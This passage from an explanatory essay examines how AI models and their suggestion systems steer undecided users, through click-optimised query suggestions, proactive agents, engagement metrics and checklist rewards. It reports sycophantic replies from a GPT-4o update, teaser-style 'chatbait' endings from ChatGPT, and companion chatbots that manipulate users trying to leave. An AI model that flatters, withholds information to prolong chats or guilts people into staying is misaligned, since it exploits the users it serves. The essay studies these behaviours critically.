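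The proactive offers appeared without any system prompt, so the models must have learned to make them in training. The test can't show whether they learned this from the original training text or from later rewards. A high rate of offers doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted return visits, because raters may have found the offers useful. The test also doesn't show how people with undefined goals fare, since most of its instructions ask for something definite. The March figures may not hold for the models behind the newest personal agents, GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 at Anthropic.

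### Buttons with the next question already written

Many assistants also show a few clickable questions below each answer, often written by a separate model with its own instructions and training. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on suggestions in online shopping, prints the instructions for one such generator. If the user's intention is clear and specific, the generator should broaden the scope with complementary or exploratory questions. If it is clear but broad, the generator should narrow it, and if it is unclear, it should "infer 3 probable questions". The generator therefore suggests a next step in every case, and when the intention is unclear, it guesses what the user might mean instead of asking what she wants. The suggestions must also be written from the user's perspective, as though she had thought of them herself.

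*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese search company Baidu trains its query suggestion generator. The generator receives the user's question, the assistant's answer, the earlier conversation and a profile with details such as age and interests. It also receives queries from Baidu's logs that other users typed in the same session as a similar question. In one example, a 35-year-old interested in fitness asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism, and the generator suggests "Best fasting methods for beginners", although the user hasn't said they want to fast.

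A second model, trained on two weeks of click logs, predicts how likely people are to click each suggestion. The generator writes several sets of suggestions and is trained to favour the sets with the highest predicted clicks. When Min and colleagues trained for predicted clicks alone, the generator's *click-through rate* (the share of displayed suggestions that people click) rose 60%, but its diversity score fell from 86 to 66 out of 100, because the suggestions that attract clicks tend to resemble one another. Adding a separate reward for diversity restored that score to 86 and raised the click-through rate further, to 70% above the starting point. Diversity matters to an undecided user because three versions of one idea give her little to compare.

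In *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen unit had a language model list several things the user might want, and human annotators checked the lists. The researchers then rewarded the suggestion generator for covering as many of these goals as possible. The reward for each question gives a weight of 0.6 to a quality checklist and 0.4 to predicted clicks. In a one-week test with real users, the new generator drew 16.7% more clicks than the version then in production. Clicks seem to carry some information about quality, because human judges liked the suggestions less when the researchers removed clicks from the reward.

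Other generators work before the user has typed anything. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, describes a system for users who "have a vague need but no explicit query intent". It reports that roughly 20% of the people who open ByteDance's assistant leave without starting a conversation. The system summarises a user's past sessions and picks out interests she is likely to return to. It then writes a list of opening questions, and its training rewards questions that users are likely to click, that lead to more sessions afterwards and that differ from one another.

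In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a user had asked about AI trends, anime characters and costumes, and had requested a translation of a Latin article on philosophy. The system discarded the translation as noise and suggested, among other things, a character who would be easy for a beginner to dress up as. Overall, the opening questions leaned towards topics that Zheng and colleagues call easy to engage with and consumption-oriented, such as entertainment.

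The effects were small. In live tests of more than a month, clicks rose by about 9.4% and the number of days on which people used the assistant by about 0.18%. The paper's abstract gives figures ten times as large, but its results table is in parts per thousand. The share of users who started a conversation rose by about 0.13%, so nearly everyone who would have left without typing still left. Even so, ByteDance put the system into a product with hundreds of millions of users. The phone maker OPPO does something similar with its assistant Xiaobu, which has over 150 million monthly users. *InitGen* (2026) describes how Xiaobu uses people's history, profile and location to propose questions as soon as they open it, with click-through rate as the main measure of success.

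### Assistants that start without a request

A suggested question appears only when the user opens the app, but Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, does research overnight and presents a set of cards each morning. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argues that asking questions is "limited by what you know to ask for" and always leaves the next step to the user. The cards draw on past chats, feedback and, if the user allows it, email and calendar, and might contain ideas for dinner or the next steps in training for a triathlon. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that Pulse helps even when people don't think to ask or don't know how.

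Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called ChatGPT Pulse "a new feed to scroll". OpenAI had tried to avoid this comparison by delivering the cards once a day and ending them with a message that there are no more. Users can also rate the cards or request topics for the next morning.

Personal agents, which can also carry out tasks, have since taken the idea further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that OpenAI launched one called Dots on 29 September 2026 and said that it presents its work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, which goes through the help pages, reports that a dot with no assigned task can read the user's connected accounts and save private notes. In this mode, it can't send messages, change anything in those accounts or control a browser. At launch, users couldn't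 view or edit the individual memories that a dot had saved, so they couldn't easily trace a suggestion back to its source. Dots was at first available mainly to people on OpenAI's Pro plan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December at no extra cost.

Anthropic's version, Claude Duet, has been in limited testing since October. It sends a short daily briefing with a list of action items and checks the user's accounts every few hours. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes the company as saying it is still testing how well Duet judges when to message people, the job Amazon gave to its trigger model. Users will be able to set how often Duet writes and about what. Meta's agent, Muse, had more than 10 million downloads in a little over a month, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal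 assistants could reshape the digital economy*.

Many of these products' suggestions are modest and serve a goal the user clearly has. In an example from GoogleWatchBlog's *Android Auto* (2026), a friend texts a driver to ask where they are meeting for Pilates, and Google's Gemini finds the confirmation email and offers the address as a button.

In *Profoundly Proactive*, the technology blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) calls the new assistants "insanely powerful" but says that most people still have no idea what to do with them. When OpenAI tested Pulse with college students, many began to find it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. The woman with three free months couldn't have told it that. Her morning cards would have come from her old chats, her calendar and an inbox probably still full of work messages.

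## What happens when suggestions are chosen for engagement

An assistant could answer the same message with a plan, a question or a teaser, so the company running it needs a way to decide which kind of reply to keep. A common method is a randomised test, in which the company shows one version to some users and another to the rest, then picks the winner by comparing whichever user behaviour it has chosen to measure.

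### Two replies to the same question

Suppose 1,000 people write "I have three free months. What should I do?" and the company randomly splits them into two groups of 500 (all the numbers here are invented). One group gets a short reply suggesting that they plan nothing for two weeks, then write down what they missed and what they didn't. The other group gets the twelve-week plan.

| | Short reply | Twelve-week plan |
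|---|---|---|
| Came back the next day | 60 of 500 (12%) | 275 of 500 (55%) |
| Three months later, would choose the same again | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

The company's logs contain the figures in the first row within a day. Nobody collects those in the second row, because someone would have to write to people three months later and ask. The company therefore goes by the return rate and gives everyone the plan. Its staff can do this in good faith, because people rarely go back to something they dislike, so a reply that brings 55% of them back looks good.

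The 42% is also an average over two groups. Suppose 100 of the 500 had already decided to retrain, and 90 of them are glad of the plan. The other 400 were undecided, and 120 of them (30%) are glad. The plan is a good reply for someone who wants to retrain but a poor one for most of the undecided. Everyone typed the same sentence, so the logs don't show who was in which group.

Different invented numbers would give a different answer. Two empty weeks might make some people miserable, and a daily check-in might get them out of the house. The example shows only that return visits and later endorsement can favour different suggestions. But companies do select suggestions based on return visits, as ByteDance does with its assistant's opening questions.

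### More use, less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a popular product can leave its users worse off even when the platform sincerely wants them to be happy, because the platform infers what people want from what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would move the bowl somewhere else.

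Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person actually wants. The user goes through a stream of items one at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues had posts and videos in mind, but an item could also be a chatbot's reply. Four quantities matter:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she is still interested.
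- *W* is the value she would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then takes the next item automatically.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v̄* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. This unwanted phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs her *W*. Adding the phases gives

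expected benefit = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

In an example with *W* = 1 and *v̄* = 1.5, the span starts at 0.9 and there is no moreishness. The user looks at ten items and gains half a unit from each, for a total benefit of 5. The platform then changes its content in various ways.

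| Change to the content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| It stays interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| It becomes more moreish | 0.9 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| It becomes more moreish still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| It becomes slightly more moreish than that | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow from 10 items to 13 whether the content becomes more interesting or more moreish, but the first change raises the user's benefit by 1.5 and the second cuts it by 3. A platform that measures session length cannot tell which has happened. If it keeps adding moreishness for as long as sessions lengthen, it will stop at 15 items, where the benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this method always reduces the benefit to zero, whatever the starting values, when only moreishness changes. If the platform then adds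 slightly more, the user quits, even though her sessions had been getting longer until that point.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since enjoyable things tend to have some of it. Suppose the items also become more valuable as *p* increases, with *v̄* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The longest sessions, at about 18.6 items, again give the user no benefit. In June 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to be "more fun to talk to" and said it had also become better at understanding the goal behind a question, according to *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026). A change like that might raise both *p* and *v̄*, and longer conversations alone wouldn't show whether users had benefited.

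The model assumes that the reflective self has a settled view of what each item is worth and can judge correctly whether a visit will pay off, which doesn't fit an undecided person. The woman with three free months can't say what a check-in about her certificate is worth until she knows whether she wants the certificate. If she comes to want it because of the plan, the plan has also changed what the check-ins are worth to her. For her, *v̄* depends partly on the suggestion, which makes it even harder to recover from her behaviour.

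### What people approve of

Asking users for their opinion, as the thumbs-up button does, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 came out of a process that rewarded this kind of approval. The broadcaster KRDO collected some of its replies. One user described a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley, in which they had apparently saved a toaster at the expense of some cows and cats. ChatGPT replied that the choice wasn't wrong, "it's just revealing". Another user said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

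OpenAI announced the update's withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and promised to revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August it added that it was working on measuring usefulness over the long term and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and considered the problem industry-wide.

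OpenAI's explanation is about momentary approval and leaves open how much return visits counted in the decision to release the update. The episode is therefore good evidence that selecting for approval can go wrong, but weaker evidence about selecting for use. The failure was also unusually easy to spot, because people posted the toaster reply for its absurdity and would have no such reason to post a sensible twelve-week plan.

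Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for subtler cases in 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They searched for *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's grade, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

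Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate was roughly 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but that figure includes moderate cases as well as severe ones. It was about 5% for healthcare and wellness and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

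In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Some people who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives came back to say they regretted it, and one summary includes the quote "It wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential was for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that users had already acted against their own values, often because they were expressing regret. Users who had come to believe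 something false gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

These ratings are limited evidence because only some users press the buttons, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that handed the decision back to them. The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's own training would make the problem worse, using a *preference model*, which developers train to predict which replies people will prefer and then use as a reward signal. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed, so this model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, neither encouraged the behaviour nor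 did much to prevent it.

The study probably undercounts cases like the three-month plan, because Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone from one chat to the next. In their grading scheme, a conversation reaches the moderate level for actions when a user regularly hands over significant decisions and keeps asking "what should I do". A woman who opens a new chat every morning and asks once what to do today might get a mild grade each time.

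### Holding back the next sentence

A company that wants more messages can leave something unsaid instead of flattering users. Complaints about the ends of ChatGPT's replies began with plain offers. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes two failed attempts to stop them, first with a setting that seemed designed to turn them off and then with an instruction not to ask follow-up questions. Telling ChatGPT never to end a response with a question worked.

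Some closing offers at least tell the user what they would get. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes an answer about heart valve surgery that ended by offering to explain the risks, the survival rates and which famous people had had the operation. A patient could choose the survival rates from that list, although the article calls the offer clickbait. A teaser gives the user much less information to decide with. In March 2026, ChatGPT ended an answer about a shaggy haircut called a wolf cut by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without naming it.

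MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* traces that example to a Reddit discussion on 7 March, four days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) had presented the model as smoother in conversation, with fewer "unnecessary dead ends". Some users complained that the promised secret never came or didn't exist. In mid-March, OpenAI updated the model to reduce what its release notes called "teaser-style phrasing". TechRound reports that the notes listed phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…", though the second can also introduce an ordinary offer. This timing fits the dates in the LessWrong test.

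Nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain why the teasers appeared. MediaCat UK points to a commercial motive, since 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025 and heavier use would make the product more attractive to advertisers. It also suggests that the teasers could have emerged without a plan, because people in tests may have asked more follow-up questions after a teaser, which led the system to produce more teasers. OpenAI didn't respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment. The quick correction is some evidence against a deliberate strategy, but OpenAI could also have dropped a deliberate tactic because it annoyed people.

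Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and mostly earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 trials per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) tried to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did so, which shows that a companion app can work without this behaviour.

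The researchers then ran an experiment to see whether such replies keep people chatting. In it, 1,161 adults each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on a GPT-4 model, and then had to send a ready-made goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

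| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent (average) | Further seconds spent (average) | Effect size for messages (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | |
| Mentions "one more thing" before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 | 1.31 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 0.61 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 0.67 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 0.53 |
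| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 0.43 |

The effect size *d* is the difference from the plain farewell in standard deviations, and 1.31 is very large for a psychology experiment. In absolute terms, the "one more thing" line added about three messages and 80 seconds. Curiosity explained part of this, and anger explained part of the effect of all five replies, since some people wrote back to object. Enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of the people had restated that they were leaving.

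In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity line worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. After the longer chat, people who saw it scored about 68 out of 100 for curiosity, compared with 52 for those who got a plain farewell. But the two groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally (57 and 58). In Kleinberg's terms, this looks like a rise in *p* with no change in *v̄*, although expected enjoyment is only a rough measure of value.

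De Freitas and colleagues also asked 1,137 people to imagine using such an app and to read one of the replies. Intention to stop using the app was 74 out of 100 after the arm-grabbing reply, 46 after a plain one and 43 after the curiosity line. The difference between the last two was not significant, even though people rated the curiosity line as more manipulative. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would therefore remove the arm-grabbing reply and keep the curiosity line, which held people longest.

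The participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may not have been in a hurry to leave. Staying an extra 80 seconds is also not evidence that anyone would come back the next day. All the participants had a definite intention, even if it was only to log off. Someone who opened the app with nothing in mind would presumably be no harder to keep there, but the study didn't include anyone like that.

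### Whether coming back shows usefulness

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company isn't trying to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and it announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

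There is a good argument for preferring return visits to session length, because staying for one more item can be an impulse, while opening the app again the next day is more of a decision. In the model from Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to visit, and she does so only if she expects to gain overall. Return visits would then rule out the worst products but wouldn't rank the others, since the user in the worked example comes back whether her benefit is 6.5 or 2. The argument also holds only if the reflective self really makes that decision. A daily check-in gives people a reason to return that the assistant itself created, and some will open it out of habit or guilt.

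OpenAI's remark that less time can mean a conversation worked applies to fewer visits too. The person who followed the short reply and spent two weeks by the sea had no reason to come back the next day, but she counted as a failure in the company's test.

The size of the difference depends heavily on how long the company waits before counting returns. Most people have other needs, so someone who got good advice about her summer may return a few weeks later to have a letter translated. If 85% of the people who got the plan and 80% of those who got the short reply used the assistant in the following month (again, invented figures), the monthly return rates would be nearly the same, even though the daily rate is much higher for the plan. Monthly returns are reasonable evidence that the assistant as a whole is useful, but a high daily rate does little to show that a particular reply was right.

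OpenAI's other standard, whether people have done what they came for, is better, but it only works when they come with a specific goal. It works for a user who wants to understand her lab results, one of the examples in the statement. The woman with three free months came for a suggestion, so any suggestion she accepted would meet the standard.

The company has since extended its use of both return visits and personal history. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), since August ChatGPT has ranked plugins (add-on tools) by whether people keep using them after installation. That seems a fair test, because someone who installs a calendar tool generally knows what it is for. The same month, some paying users began to see homepage suggestions based on their past conversations and connected tools. After a few weeks of check-ins, the woman's suggestions would probably concern her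 certificate.

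## What happens when suggestions are chosen for efficiency

An assistant can lead an undecided person astray even when its developer has no interest in return visits. Suppose the developer rewards only completed tasks, which seems more honest than rewarding engagement because the user finishes and leaves. The woman with three free months didn't bring a task, but replies that turn her question into one will score well whether or not she needed one.

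### From a wish to a checklist

Developers have a practical reason to like tasks that a program can mark as done. A model in training writes far more replies than people could read, so its developers need an automatic score. Advice, unlike arithmetic, has no right answers to check against. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a weighted list of criteria for each question and scores replies against it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses yes-or-no requirements in a similar way. Each requirement is meant to be objective and to cover a single aspect of quality, which makes it easier to check. A particular concern was rewarding bad replies, because this often harms training more than failing to reward good ones.

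Suppose a language model writes the list below for grading answers to "I have three free months. What should I do?" A grader uses it to mark both the twelve-week plan and the short reply that suggested planning nothing for two weeks and then writing down what she missed. The list and marks are invented.

| Requirement | Twelve-week plan | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | Yes | Yes |
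| Recommends a specific goal | Yes | No |
| Covers all three months | Yes | No |
| Sets out steps with dates | Yes | No |
| Gives a way to measure progress | Yes | No |
| Total | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These requirements are reasonable, but all except "answers the question directly" assume that she wants a plan. A better list could correct for this by adding pitfalls, or common mistakes, which the lists in *Rubrics as Rewards* can include. One could be "assumes that she wants to go back to work". If every other item is worth one point, avoiding that pitfall would have to be worth more than four for the short reply to score higher. The result therefore depends heavily on who writes the list, and here a model writes it based on one sentence from her.

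The list can also carry over assumptions from an earlier reply. *CM2* (2026), which trains models to use software tools over several turns, builds its checklists from recorded conversations. A language model infers from the record what the user intended and which outcomes the task required, then breaks these into items that a judge can mark as pass or fail. This is reasonable for booking a flight. If the method were applied to the woman's conversation, the record would already contain the plan, and the inferred intention would probably include one too. These papers aren't about life advice, and nobody outside the companies knows how much scores of this kind have shaped today's assistants.

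Like the return rate, the score is available long before anyone knows how the summer went. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that training models to give people what they want works when users can judge success immediately. It works less well for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where what people want to hear often differs from what is good for them.

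### What can be finished

Each way of spending three months leaves some record, but some records reflect the purpose of the activity much more closely than others.

| Use of the three months | What a program could record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Modules finished, exam passed | Whether she wants the work it qualifies her for |
| Daily habit | Days in a row | Whether the habit is worth keeping |
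| Rest | Hours slept | Whether she feels rested |
| Wandering | Distance walked, towns visited | Anything she came across by chance |
| A long friendship | Calls made, messages sent | Whether the two of them are closer |

Goals such as earning a certificate or keeping a schedule lose little when a system turns them into efficient tasks, since earning a certificate mostly means passing the exam. The system either leaves rest out of its suggestions or turns it into a sleep target. It turns a friendship into a reminder to phone someone on Thursdays, which may be useful, though the friend might not like learning that she was an item on a list.

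*GROW* (2026), a paper on an AI wellbeing coach, includes a prompt that explicitly turns a broad wellbeing goal into a measurable one. The coach first asks what feels most important for the user's wellbeing and, if she needs examples, can suggest sleep, stress relief, friendships or study rhythm. It then helps her build a "SMART" goal (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) with a weekly target in counts, frequency or minutes, so that the app can track progress automatically. Even a user who answers "friendships" will therefore end up with a numerical weekly target. The coach does ask about her values before it proposes anything, and it checks that the goal feels realistic to her.

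In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026), chaplains who built and tried out chatbots described them as wanting to meet goals, collect information and produce a great deal of text. The chaplains themselves valued conversations without a goal and emphasised that they rarely try to "fix" anyone. Their work differs from career advice, but an undecided person might need either.

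### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what can happen once a number stands in for something a person cares about. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes his description, in which someone's values are rich and subtle, or still developing that way, until a setting, technology or institution presents a simplified and usually numerical version, which takes over. Because the description includes values that are still developing, it is relevant to undecided people, who have fewer settled values of their own to weigh against the number.

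*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a relative of Nguyen's who had planned a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had fallen short of their daily goals.

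Law school rankings are another of his examples. According to the website Big Think, he writes that applicants set aside their particular needs and "adopt a prefabricated value system", after which the schools prioritise whatever the ranking counts to attract them. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, he also absorbed his own profession's journal rankings without anyone telling him to, grew bored with his writing and nearly left philosophy before he dropped the rankings and followed his curiosity.

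Nguyen thinks simple measures have an advantage both in private reasoning and in justifying oneself to others. When a former colleague asks the woman how her summer is going, for example, "I've finished six modules" is an easy answer, while "I'm sleeping better and I've been thinking about my father" takes longer to say and invites questions.

There is a good defence of metrics. The holiday story comes from someone who wanted to go to the opera, and John and Shelley might have said that they were finally looking after their health. Nguyen says he is guessing that they never consciously decided to put steps first. People can also use metrics to correct self-deception, since a person who feels that she exercises plenty may find that she walks 2,000 steps a day. Institutions need standard measures to compare people they don't know, and Nguyen accepts that this need is in real tension with values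 tailored to the individual.

Measurable goals can also help people act. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that people struggle to formulate effective goals on their own. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), a chatbot that helped people set goals improved their progress. The best-supported explanation was that the chatbot made people feel accountable, rather than that their goals fitted them better. This supports the defenders' view that such goals work, but if accountability drives progress, a daily check-in could help an undecided user finish a certificate she doesn't want about as well as one she does.

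### Feeling faster and being faster

A trial with programmers is unusually good evidence that people need measurement to correct their impressions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

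METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, and reported the results of both studies in an update, METR (2026).

| Developers | Start of data | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten from the original trial | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

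Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

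Some developers also said they now attempted different kinds of task, ones suited to AI. This matters more here than the speed figures because the tool had changed which tasks they chose without suggesting any. They might have picked better tasks or merely more convenient ones, and the trial's time records don't show which.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Some of the extra output was presumably work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. These figures are self-reports, and similar self-reports proved wrong in the original trial. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result.

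### Whether AI removes work or adds it

People who work faster with AI may take on more work instead of going home earlier. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they observed staff on site two days a week and held about forty interviews. In the university's account of the study, Counts writes that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and extended work into more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to.

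Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review* that describes how this happened. Workers ran several AI agents at once, or wrote code by hand while AI produced another version. They also revived long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background. An old task may be at the bottom of a list because nobody had time for it or because nobody cared much about it. Once AI has made both kinds easy to do, the list no longer helps to tell them apart.

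The study covered one company in an industry that adopted AI early, and it had no comparison group working without AI. Many people do report saving time. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, half of the respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, and 37% said they had experienced it. Only 18% raised what Anthropic calls illusory productivity, where checking the AI's work or meeting higher expectations uses up the time saved, though nearly all of them had seen it happen. One freelance software engineer in France said the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed. Self-employed people were the most likely to mention both the benefit and the problem, perhaps because the faster pace affects them directly, without an employer in between.

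### Narrower science without any suggestions

Scientists have more freedom than most employees to choose what they work on, and efficiency seems to affect their choices as well. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, checked its results against expert labels, and found 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

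Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To compare the range of topics, the researchers used software that places each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew equal-sized batches of papers with and without AI and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

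In most of these studies, the AI sorted images or found patterns in data rather than proposing research questions. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost nothing about why scientists had applied AI to some topics and not others, but that the availability of data did matter. Scientists moved towards questions the tools could handle and were more likely to leave behind those with little data, such as questions about the origins of natural phenomena. Similarly, the woman's tiredness doesn't come with modules, deadlines and marks, as her certificate does.

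The narrowing is small, and Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish that AI caused it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), an independent study of 227 million works, also found AI-based research concentrated in fewer topics. However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links the use of AI to greater novelty as well as more citations, though the results depend heavily on how researchers adopt it. These findings are compatible, because each paper can be more original than average while the papers as a group concentrate on the same areas. Hao and colleagues' data offer some support for this, since the work that followed from a single AI paper was slightly broader in scope than the work that followed from a non-AI paper.

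The pattern may also depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Joshua Gans. In these models, limited AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists stay there, while sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel research.

When AI suggests research questions, the ideas cluster more tightly than human ones. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 research ideas. The average distance between ideas in the same research area was 0.554, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers, even though the prompts called for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Switching between language models didn't help much, because ideas from different models were still closer together (0.570) than human papers.

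Mathematics was the only one of twelve fields without this pattern. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas. OpenAI has since released more capable models. The comparison is also a little unfair, since one program run many times is bound to repeat itself more than many separate laboratories. But when a million people ask the same assistant what to do with a free summer, they are also running one program many times, much as Tang and Yang did.

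### Which values the advice favours

No published study appears to have measured whether assistants favour productive uses of time when people ask open questions about their lives. Evidence that they do would strengthen the concern about efficiency. Anthropic's research on personal guidance, for instance, examined how often Claude gave excessive praise or validation, not which values its advice promoted.

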